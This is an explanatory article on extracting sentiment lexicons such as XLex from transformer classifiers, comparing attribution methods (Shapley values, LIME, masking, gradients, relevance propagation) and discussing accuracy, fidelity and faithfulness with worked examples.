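# Sentiment lexicons extracted from transformer models as explanations of the models' decisions

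## What an extracted lexicon is and what standing in for a model requires

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words, each with a fixed positive or negative score or label. Programs use these lists for sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable view. The oldest widely used list, the General Inquirer of 1966, has 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words. Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, learn the same task from labelled examples and usually make fewer mistakes, but nobody can tell from their internal numbers why they classified a text as they did. An extracted lexicon is a sentiment lexicon whose scores come from a trained transformer classifier, called the source model.

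A list of a few thousand words fits in a spreadsheet, and anyone can use it to look up why a sentence came out negative. That ease of use does not show that the list is also informative about the transformer.

### How a lexicon classifies a text

The program splits the text into words, usually drops punctuation and function words such as "the", looks up each remaining word and adds the scores it finds. A sum above zero means positive and a sum below zero means negative. In symbols:

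S(text) = Σ s(w) · count(w)

Here s(w) is the score of word w, count(w) is the number of times it occurs, and the sum runs over the words in the lexicon. If the lexicon has labels instead of scores, s(w) is +1 for positive words and −1 for negative words, so the sum is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones.

In *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), Taboada, Brooke and colleagues scored words by hand from −5 to +5. Their list gives "masterpiece" 5, "inspire" 2 and "delay" −1. Adding these scores for the sentence "a masterpiece that inspired me despite the delay" gives 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, which is positive. An early version of their program scored only adjectives and divided the sum by the number of adjectives. Dividing keeps long texts from accumulating large totals and never changes the sign.

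The textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a more cautious rule. It computes weighted counts of positive and negative words, and labels a text only when one count is more than a chosen multiple of the other. If the multiple is 1, this is the same as taking the sign of the difference between the counts. If it is 2, a text with a positive count of 3 and a negative count of 2 gets no label. Under either rule, a text with no listed words gets no label. A lexicon's coverage is the share of texts that contain enough of its words to be labeled.

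A word contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, so word order doesn't affect the score. A lexicon is therefore an additive model, whose output is a constant (here zero) plus a fixed score for each word present. "Not good" scores the same as "good" unless someone adds a rule for negation, as Taboada and colleagues did.

### The Loughran-McDonald dictionary

An expert dictionary is a sentiment lexicon whose entries people chose and labelled. The standard one in finance is the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, which was created because a general-purpose list worked badly on financial text. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) counted the negative words of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a list from psychology and sociology, in 50,115 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. Words that are not typically negative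 in a financial context made up 73.8% of the count. Among them were "tax", "cost", "capital", "liability" and "vice", which in a 10-K mostly appears as part of "vice-president". Some of these words also made the count depend partly on a company's industry. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, the word "mine" alone accounted for over a quarter of the Harvard negative count.

To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald compiled every word in the 10-Ks of 1994 to 2008. They judged the most likely use in a financial text of each word that occurred in at least 5% of the documents, then added inflected forms. The result was 2,337 negative words and 353 positive ones. About half of the negative words also appear in the Harvard list with its inflections, but "felony", "litigation" and "restated" do not. The positive list is short because companies so often use positive words to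 report bad news ("did not benefit"). For the same reason, they checked for "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" within the three words before a positive word. They did not check negative words this way because they did not expect companies to write phrases like "not terrible earnings".

The 2011 paper also introduced lists for uncertainty, litigious language, strong modal words such as "must" and weak ones such as "might". The University of Notre Dame's page for the dictionary, *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024), adds a seventh category, constraining, and records the year each word entered or left a category. Only the positive and negative lists matter for classifying sentiment.

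Loughran and McDonald decided against letting the data pick the most influential words for their dictionary, because managers who learned of a short list would avoid the words on it. Extracted lexicons are built in roughly the way they rejected. They also judged their word lists by market outcomes, such as stock returns in the days after a filing, trading volume and later volatility. Researchers usually compare the dictionary with extracted lexicons on a different task, labelling single sentences the way human readers do.

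### What a transformer classifier does

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for "good" in "not good" becomes different from the vector for "good" in "good value". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each class.

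With two classes, the log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the positive class, so each can be computed from the other. A probability of 0.9 gives log odds of about 2.2, 0.5 gives zero, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. Like a lexicon's sum, the log odds are a number whose sign gives the predicted class, so it makes sense to ask whether a sum of fixed word scores can reproduce a transformer's output.

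Rizinski, Peshov and colleagues extracted a lexicon called XLex in *Sentiment Analysis in Finance* (2024). They started from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of the language model BERT that had already learned general English from a large body of text. It has 24 layers, 16 attention heads (attention computations that run side by side) and 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it small compared with the language models of 2026. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training for one task, on a small set of 1,748 labelled sentences from financial news, half positive and half negative. They held back another 438 sentences for testing.

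Each of the 2,690 positive and negative entries in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary is a statement about a word. None of RoBERTa's 355 million parameters can be read this way, because training adjusts them all together to reduce errors, and any one word's effect on the output depends on how 24 layers mix it with its neighbours. Some researchers have read attention weights as reasons for a model's decisions, since each weight is attached to particular tokens. *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute over this reading. Attention weights have no sign, so a high weight on a word does not show whether the word pushed the prediction towards positive or negative, and some researchers found that randomly shuffling the weights barely changed a model's predictions.

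### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A user can claim that an extracted lexicon classifies well, that it gives the same answers as its source model, or that its scores show what drove the model's decisions. The first claim concerns accuracy, which is how often the lexicon's answers match human labels. The second concerns fidelity, which is how closely the lexicon's output matches the source model's, whether or not either is correct. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines both terms. The same formula can measure both if the human labels are replaced with the model's output when calculating fidelity.

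A lexicon's accuracy doesn't determine how often it agrees with its source model, although the two are calculated in similar ways. For example, the model might correctly classify nine of ten texts as positive or negative, and the lexicon eight. They agree on nine texts if the lexicon also misclassifies the one the model got wrong, and on seven if it doesn't.

| | Model wrong on | Lexicon wrong on | Same answer on |
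|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error is also the lexicon's | text 1 | texts 1 and 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Errors fall on different texts | text 1 | texts 2 and 3 | 7 of 10 |

With only two classes, two classifiers that both mislabel a text must give it the same label, so a shared error counts as agreement. If their accuracies are a and b, both above one half, their agreement can range from a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate can therefore agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of the texts.

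The agreement of seven in ten in the table's second row is slightly less than chance would produce. Two unrelated classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 80% would both be right on 72% of texts and both wrong on 2%, so they would agree on 74%. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, study a measure that subtracts this chance agreement. Researchers use it mainly to compare image classifiers with people. It is 1 for classifiers that always err together and 0 for independent ones. On the ten texts, it is about 0.62 in the first case and −0.15 in the second. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items, so a few hundred sentences give only a rough idea of whether a lexicon shares its source model's mistakes.

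Accuracy and fidelity can also conflict. When the model misclassifies a sentence and the lexicon classifies it correctly, the lexicon gains accuracy but loses fidelity. A lexicon that stands in for the model should therefore reproduce the model's errors.

The third claim is about faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a lexicon, this means that the word scores reflect what drove the model's decisions. The paper describes a common working assumption in the field, which implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. But a lexicon with high fidelity can still be unfaithful. Suppose that in a set of product reviews the words "broken" and "refund" always occur together, and that the model's output depends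 only on "refund". A lexicon that puts the whole negative score on "broken" matches the model on every one of those reviews but is wrong about why. A review that mentions a broken product and no refund would reveal the mistake.

Six years later, researchers still use this definition but disagree about how to test it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests researchers rely on give results that vary across tasks and models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that, at a minimum, the test must be one the explanation could fail. It also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A lexicon could therefore be faithful enough for film reviews but not for annual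 reports.

### Why plausible scores prove little

An explanation is plausible if it looks reasonable to people, and plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Readers approve of a lexicon with "excellent" at the top and "fraud" at the bottom because it matches what they already know about English, and they would approve of it just as much if the model had ignored both words. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Their example of the harm from confusing the two is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

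Faithful scores can also look absurd. Taboada and colleagues describe a simpler classifier, a support vector machine with a weight for each word, that labelled film reviews with 85.1% accuracy. It classifies a review by adding up these weights, so they are faithful by construction. Its most negative words included "plot", "video", "tv", "series" and "2". Sequels and films adapted from video games or television tend to get worse reviews, and the weights reflected that. Someone tidying the list would delete these words, and it would then no longer describe the classifier.

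### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Whether those odd entries are a defect or a discovery depends on what the reader wants to learn. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same distinction with health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four facts about each person, leaving out body mass index. They then explained it with two versions of the Shapley value, a way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs explains the model, and it correctly gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it. The version that respects the correlations explains the world the data came from, so it gave body mass index some credit for being correlated with inputs that the model did use.

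In a lexicon, the second kind of score can give weight to a word that the model ignores but that often appears beside words it uses. This would mislead an auditor, who wants to know what a particular model responds to. The auditor needs fidelity and faithfulness, even if the resulting list looks strange. Chen and colleagues tested a similar need on loan applicants by changing the features that each kind of explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell far more when the changes followed explanations true to the model than when they followed explanations true to the data. An auditor also needs access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates the importance of inputs from data and recorded predictions alone, so its explanations can at best be true to the data.

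Geng and colleagues judge extracted lexicons by whether the scores carry over to other collections of text and whether people find the words sensible. They write for social scientists who want to know, for example, which words typify empathetic people, and who have little interest in the quirks of one classifier. Plausibility is a fair criterion here because the claim is about language and the people who use it.

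An analyst sorting news as it arrives may care about neither kind of explanation. Accuracy, coverage and speed are enough for this work, and Rizinski and colleagues point out that dictionary methods need little computing power and can run on a mobile phone. Fidelity matters to the analyst if the firm tested and approved the transformer but runs the lexicon in its place, because the approval was based on the transformer's answers.

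## Scoring the words of a single sentence

To extract a lexicon, researchers first divide the source model's output on one text among the text's words. Each word's share is its attribution score, a positive or negative number for how much the word contributed to that output. A word's score varies from text to text, and researchers usually average these scores to get the fixed score in the lexicon. For XLex, Rizinski and colleagues used SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Other methods would also have scored every word, but their scores can differ from SHAP's in size and even in sign.

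### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the model's output. Imagine starting from an empty text, adding the words one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output. The change depends on which words are already there, so a word's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which the words could be added. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, give the standard formula:

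φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Take the text "not good" and suppose that the model's log odds are 0 for an empty text, −0.4 for "not" alone, +2 for "good" alone and −1.5 for both words together. (The numbers are invented.) There are two orders:

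| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| "good" first | −3.5 | +2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.95 | +0.45 |

Separately, the two words score −0.4 and +2, which add up to +1.6. The model's output for the phrase is 3.1 lower, and the Shapley value subtracts half of the difference from each word's score. This leaves "good" with less than a quarter of the +2 it scores alone.

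The two values add up to −1.5, the model's output. Shapley values always sum to the output minus a base value, which is the output when no words are present and is 0 here. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, lists this property with three others: words that play the same role get equal values, a word that never changes the output gets zero, and when two outputs are added together, each word's values for them are added too. No other way of dividing the output has all four properties.

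A lexicon that adds up word scores from zero leaves out the model's base value. If a model gives an empty text log odds of 0.6, the word scores for any text will add up to 0.6 less than the model's output, even though each score is a correct Shapley value.

### Partition SHAP

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the model has to process every possible subset of the sentence's words, and a 20-word sentence has about a million. *PE* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to average over a random sample of the orders in which the words can be added.

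Partition SHAP, which the SHAP software offers for text, reduces the number of model runs by grouping adjacent words. It computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players in groups. According to *Dimensions of Power* (2026), other groups are included whole or left out, while the members of a word's own group join one at a time. With four words in two pairs, this leaves 12 of the 16 possible sets, because it rules out the four that take one word from each pair. With eight words in two groups of four, it leaves 60 of 256. Splitting the groups into smaller groups saves more runs, and *ShapBPT* (2026) credits SHAP's Partition Explainer with pioneering such hierarchies for images. *SCAR* (2025) applied Owen values to phrases in generated text, also to reduce the number of model runs.

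The drawback is that a word's score now depends on where the group boundaries fall. If a boundary separates "not" from "good", the model only processes the two words together when the rest of the other group is also present. For a text of only two words, the Owen and Shapley values are the same.

### Masking, LIME and single words

Masking, also known as occlusion, scores a word as the output for the full text minus the output with only that word masked. This takes one model run per word, plus one for the full text. In "not good", masking "good" changes the log odds from −1.5 to −0.4, so "good" scores −1.1. Masking "not" changes them to +2, so "not" scores −3.5. The scores add up to −4.6, about three times the actual output. Masking can also give low scores to important words when others in the text have similar meanings. If a review says both "excellent" and "brilliant", removing either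 one may change the output little, so both score low.

The opposite approach is to feed the model each word by itself and measure how it classifies that one-word text. Building a lexicon this way requires by far the least computation, since the model runs only once per word in the vocabulary, regardless of the number of texts. Each word gets a single score, so no averaging is needed. However, the method ignores how the model uses context. For example, "not" scores −0.4 and "good" scores +2, so their sum of +1.6 wrongly classifies "not good" as positive.

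| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum (model's output: −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −1.95 | +0.45 | −1.5 |
| Masking one word | −3.5 | −1.1 | −4.6 |
| Single-word input | −0.4 | +2 | +1.6 |

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) looks for the additive model that best imitates the source model on texts similar to the one in question. It removes random words from the text many times, runs the model on each altered version and fits a regression to the outputs. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) gives the form that LIME and SHAP share:

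g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it isn't, and φᵢ is the word's score. The regression gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original text, and this weighting can change the result considerably. If all four versions of "not good" count equally, the scores are −1.95 and +0.45, the same as the Shapley values, although the fitted formula gives −0.725 for the full phrase instead of −1.5. If the weight halves with each missing word, "not" gets −2.47 and "good" gets −0.07. "Good" has changed sign although the model is the same. Kernel SHAP, another member of the SHAP family, fits the same formula with weights that force it to be exact for both the empty and the full text, which yields the Shapley values.

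LIME and sampled SHAP require a lot of computation. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 altered versions of each text for both methods. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) avoids most of this work by computing LIME or SHAP scores for about 400 sentences per class and training a small network to predict them. The network then scores new sentences without altering them, but it has learned to reproduce the LIME or SHAP scores, including their mistakes.

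### Gradients, relevance propagation and attention

Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can score all the words at once. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. The simplest signed score, input × gradient, multiplies each number in a word's vector by its gradient and adds up the products. It measures the model's sensitivity to small changes in the word vectors of the original text.

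Integrated gradients measures how the output builds up between a blank baseline and the full text. It moves all the word vectors in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

Here x is the input, b is the baseline, f is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full text. As with Shapley values, the scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

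For "not good", suppose that the output is −0.4a + 2b − 3.1ab, where a and b measure how far "not" and "good" have moved from blank (0) to fully present (1). This formula reproduces all four invented log odds. Integrated gradients gives −1.95 for "not" and +0.45 for "good", the same as the Shapley values, while input × gradient gives −3.5 and −1.1, the same as masking. A real transformer may not follow such a simple formula as the words go from blank to fully present, and nothing in its training data corresponds to a half-present word.

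The choice of baseline also affects the scores. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that users normally have no correct explanation to compare with, so they cannot tell which baseline is best. Integrated gradients is also slower, because it needs a gradient for every step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that explaining one film review with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took an average of 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients, 0.63 for input × gradient and 0.31 for attention.

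Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output score of one class. It passes the score backwards through the network, giving each unit a share, called its relevance, in proportion to what the unit contributed on the way forward. If a unit received +3 from one input and −1 from another, and its own relevance is 4, the inputs get 6 and −2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the model's constant terms absorb. The method takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

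Attention does not fit this scheme easily, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the words. Early versions for transformers treated the attention weights as constants. A word like "not" may affect the decision partly by changing those weights, and its score then leaves out that effect. A newer variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two quantities. Arras and colleagues describe all these rules as simplifying assumptions.

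Attention weights require no extra computation because the model produces them on every run. However, a sentiment lexicon needs scores that have a sign and are linked to a class. Attention weights have no sign, and Arras and colleagues note that they usually have no direct link to a particular class. Some methods multiply attention by gradients to connect it to a class. The version that Eggen and colleagues developed sets negative gradients to zero, so it finds words that support a class but not words that count against it. To get signed scores, a lexicon builder would have to run it for both classes and subtract one set of scores from the other.

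### What replaces a removed word

SHAP, LIME and masking all depend on the model's output for texts with words removed. The software can delete a word, replace it with a mask marker or a meaningless string, or average the outputs over several plausible substitutes. The method used affects what a word's score measures. Replacing "good" with a marker measures the effect of including the word at all, while replacing it with likely alternatives such as "bad" or "new" measures the effect of using "good" rather than another word the writer might have chosen.

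A text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages by removing either a random sentence or the same number of random words. They then measured the distance between BERT's vectors for the altered passages, as a group, and its vectors for the originals. The distance was 8.6 when words were removed and 4.1 when a sentence was removed. In a second test, a simple classifier was much better at telling passages from the originals when they were missing only five random words than when they were missing a sentence. With most models, it did little better than chance on passages missing a sentence, but with RoBERTa, the type of model behind XLex, it could detect those too.

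Rychener and colleagues therefore recommend scoring whole sentences. This doesn't help with a lexicon, which needs a score for each word.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies the distortion that masking causes, which often pushes predictions towards one class. Suppose that every gap lowers a sentiment model's log odds by 0.3, whatever word it replaces. Masking the neutral word "table" then lowers the log odds by 0.3, so "table" gets a score of +0.3. Every other neutral word gets the same false score, and averaging over more texts will not remove it.

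Their remedy adjusts the model's outputs for altered texts with a linear formula, which they fit so that an altered text tends to get the same class as the original. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions, among other tests, but the improvement they report in LIME and SHAP explanations is for brain scans. The scores also describe the adjusted model, which differs slightly from the one people use.

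### Probabilities, log odds and word fragments

Researchers can divide either a probability or the log odds among the words of a sentence. Ghosh explained probabilities, while Arras and colleagues explained the raw scores from which probabilities are computed. For a probability with a base value of 0.5, the Shapley values in "not good" are about −0.40 for "not" and +0.08 for "good".

The choice between probability and log odds matters more in texts where the model is already confident. A word that raises the log odds from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but one that raises them from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998, about a twenty-fifth as much. On the probability scale, "superb" would therefore score far less in a glowing review than in a lukewarm one, even if it added the same amount to the log odds in both. Log odds suit a lexicon better because,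 like the sum of the lexicon's word scores, they have no upper limit.

When a transformer splits a word into fragments, each fragment gets its own score. Suppose "unprofitable" becomes "un", "profit" and "able", with scores of −1.4, +0.6 and −0.1. Ghosh adds the fragments' scores, which gives −0.9 here and keeps the total for the text unchanged. Averaging them would give −0.3 and would give less weight to words with more fragments.

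The sum of the fragments' scores can differ from the score the word would have had as a single unit. If "unprofitable" is split into "un", "profit" and "able", the ordinary Shapley calculation includes texts that contain "un" and "able" but not "profit". Owen values avoid this mismatch if each word's fragments form a group. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the Owen values within a group add up to the Shapley value of the whole group, which in this case is the word.

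### How the methods compare

The methods often disagree because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods in which the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output with the same baseline and the same way of removing words. For example, the scores of +0.45 and −1.1 for "good" do not contradict each other, because one is an average over orders and the other is the effect of a single removal.

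Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, masking, input × gradient and attention × gradient on a model that sorted medical abstracts into five categories. For each pair of methods, they took the 20 most important tokens from each and divided the number of tokens that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The average was 0.27, or eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. The average was 0.31 for SHAP and LIME, and 0.19 for SHAP and attention × gradient. These averages come from only five abstracts, one per category, which the researchers picked because the content was clear.

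Eggen and colleagues tested which methods identify the words that affect a model's decision. They used BERT classifiers for SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDb (full film reviews) and AG News (news topics). Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the predicted class falls when the top-ranked words are masked, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much that probability falls when only those words are kept, so lower is better.

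| Method | SST-2 comprehensiveness | SST-2 sufficiency | IMDb comprehensiveness | IMDb sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 |
| The same attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 |

SHAP and attention × gradient were practically tied on SST-2 and each won one test on IMDb, while attention alone did much worse. On sentences of up to 15 tokens, short enough to compute exact Shapley values, SHAP's estimates scored almost the same as the exact values (0.216 and 0.215 for comprehensiveness). However, both tests mask words, as SHAP does to compute its scores, so a method could do well by picking up the model's odd reactions to masked words. The tests also ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so they did not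 check whether the signs were right.

The order changes with other models and tests. On IMDb reviews, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* used modified versions of both measures on which higher is always better. Integrated gradients scored highest on sufficiency (0.745, against 0.735 for attention), and attention scored highest on comprehensiveness (0.211). Input × gradient did worse than a random ranking on both. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, preferred integrated gradients to SHAP and attention on a small BERT-type model trained on SST-2, where SHAP's scores varied noticeably between runs. But Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words looked like plausible influences, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

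Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases that come from the explanation methods themselves. They trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on random strings of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no reason to rank one position or token above another. They then measured how unevenly each method's top choices were distributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On BERT, a plain gradient method scored between 0.39 and 0.53 for position, depending on the data, while the other five methods scored between 0.11 and 0.37. In all six combinations of model and data, the method whose top-ranked positions differed most from the other methods' was also the most biased. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method here, so they did not reveal the bias.

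For a lexicon, a bias towards certain words is worse than a bias towards certain positions. A common word appears in many positions, so averaging over texts can dilute a position bias, but a method that always favours full stops or "the" will favour them in the average too. On the random strings, ModernBERT generally showed less position bias than BERT but more word bias.

A method that disagrees with the others is therefore suspect, but agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of directly changing a model's internal features. Methods that agreed with one another did not necessarily agree with those effects. The scores located sentiment that the researchers had inserted far better than chance, but they failed to locate deletions.

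## Building the dictionary and reading a classification from it

An attribution score applies to a word in a single sentence, but a lexicon needs one score per word for all sentences. XLex, which Rizinski and colleagues first released as a preprint in 2023, converts attribution scores into lexicon scores using filters, sums and averages. Only the attribution scores require a neural network, so the remaining steps could be done in a spreadsheet, and anyone can check a finished entry by hand.

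### From source sentences to two word sets

The procedure needs a trained model and a collection of source sentences for it to classify. The model is a RoBERTa classifier that Rizinski and colleagues fine-tuned on financial news. The source sentences need no human labels, because the word scores come from the model's outputs. The researchers built three lexicons from three collections, none of which included the model's training sentences. The largest collection had 9,202 sentences of news about Nasdaq-listed companies. SHAP took about 23 hours to score them on a graphics processor, or nine seconds per sentence.

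SHAP gives each token a score between −1 and 1, which is the token's share of a probability. On this scale, a word gets a smaller score in sentences where the model is already confident, and this effect remains when XLex averages the scores.

The program then sorts the occurrences by sign. Occurrences that pushed a sentence towards positive go into a positive set, and those that pushed it towards negative go into a negative set, so the same word can be in both. For each word, each set stores the number of occurrences and the sum, average, maximum and minimum of the absolute values of their scores. "New", for example, has 426 occurrences in the positive set, with scores that add up to 38.61, and 151 in the negative set, with scores that add up to 3.24.

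The model has no neutral class, so it must classify even a sentence about an office move as positive or negative, and SHAP divides the resulting score among the words. One of the three collections consisted of 6,086 sentences that people had all labelled neutral, yet it produced a lexicon of 1,635 positive and 1,678 negative words. Loughran and McDonald left most of the vocabulary out of their dictionary because they judged it neutral. XLex has no minimum score, so it lists every word that passes the filters as positive or negative, including "abolition", which is a positive entry with an average score of 0.006.

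### Filtering and merging

The program converts the words to lowercase and deletes entries that have one or two letters, are missing from an English dictionary, or are stop words (function words such as prepositions and pronouns). The main purpose is to remove the fragments that RoBERTa's tokenizer produces when it splits a word.

These filters also remove words that can affect sentiment. "Up" and "no" have two letters, so both disappear. Many standard stop-word lists include "down" and "not". With such a list, "profit up" and "profit down" get the same score, although the deleted word may have contributed most to the model's output. The remaining word scores in a sentence also no longer add up to the model's output minus the base value.

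Fragments that are also English words pass the filters. If "unprofitable" is split into "un", "profit" and "able", the length rule deletes "un", which carries the negation, and keeps "profit" and "able" as if the writer had used those words. The procedure never rejoins the fragments. XLex uses the same tokenizer when it classifies a new text, so it looks up fragments there too.

Next, the program lemmatizes the words, which means replacing each one with its dictionary form. This creates duplicates within each set, and the program merges them by adding the counts and sums, and keeping the highest maximum and the lowest minimum. Rizinski and colleagues illustrate this with three forms of "acquire" in the positive set:

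| Form | Occurrences | Sum | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acquire | 9 | 3.05 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| acquired | 4 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| acquiring | 5 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Merged entry | 18 | 5.33 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The merged average is 5.33 divided by 18, or 0.30. The merged entry no longer shows that "acquiring" scored about half as much as the other two forms. The maximum and minimum do show that the effect of "acquire" was thirty times as large in one sentence as in another.

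### The score of a word

When a word is in both sets, the program compares its two sums and labels the word positive if the positive sum is larger, and negative otherwise. It keeps the values from the other set in separate columns, so the entry still shows how often and how strongly the word contributed to the opposite label.

Let A⁺(w) be the average of a word's scores in the positive set and A⁻(w) the average in the negative set, both without signs. If a word is missing from one set, its average there is zero. The score XLex uses for classification is:

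For a word labelled positive: s(w) = 0.3 · A⁺(w) − 0.1 · A⁻(w)

For a word labelled negative: s(w) = 0.1 · A⁺(w) − 0.3 · A⁻(w)

The average that matches the word's label therefore counts three times as much as the other average. "New" is labelled positive, with a positive average of 0.0906 and a negative average of 0.0215, so its score is 0.3 × 0.0906 − 0.1 × 0.0215, or about +0.025. "Amp" is labelled negative, with a positive average of 0.0379 and a negative average of 0.0324, so its score is 0.1 × 0.0379 − 0.3 × 0.0324, or about −0.006.

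Rizinski and colleagues chose three coefficients by trying all 125 combinations of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The third coefficient is for a combined lexicon, XLex+LM, in which each Loughran-McDonald word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. They kept the combination with the best average of accuracy and two related measures of classification quality on sentences with human labels. They did not consider agreement with RoBERTa, the lexicon's source model, so the chosen coefficients could reduce that agreement whenever doing so made more of the lexicon's classifications correct.

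The fixed amount for a Loughran-McDonald word turned out to be 0.1, four times the score of "new", so the experts' labels usually outweigh the extracted scores in the combined lexicon. When XLex is used alone, only the three-to-one ratio matters, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of their sum.

The researchers also tested a normalized version that divides each column of the lexicon by its largest value. The columns for a word's own side and its opposite side have different maxima, so normalizing changes the effective ratio between them. The scores given here are without normalization.

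### Separate averages and the net average

A simpler method would be to take all of a word's SHAP scores, with their signs, and average them. This net average is the positive sum minus the negative sum, divided by the total number of occurrences. For "new" it is (38.61 − 3.24) / 577, or about +0.061. For "amp" it is (9.73 − 10.09) / 568, or about −0.0006. The printed excerpt of the lexicon contains enough information to calculate both scores for other words:

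| Word | Positive occurrences (average) | Negative occurrences (average) | XLex score | Net average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 426 (0.091) | 151 (0.021) | +0.0250 | +0.0613 |
| amp | 257 (0.038) | 311 (0.032) | −0.0059 | −0.0006 |
| apple | 224 (0.112) | 31 (0.022) | +0.0315 | +0.0961 |
| china | 213 (0.042) | 213 (0.033) | +0.0094 | +0.0047 |
| chinese | 109 (0.027) | 139 (0.035) | −0.0079 | −0.0080 |
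| year | 77 (0.033) | 384 (0.051) | −0.0120 | −0.0368 |
| trump | 38 (0.022) | 231 (0.086) | −0.0236 | −0.0709 |
| ban | 79 (0.033) | 149 (0.067) | −0.0167 | −0.0322 |

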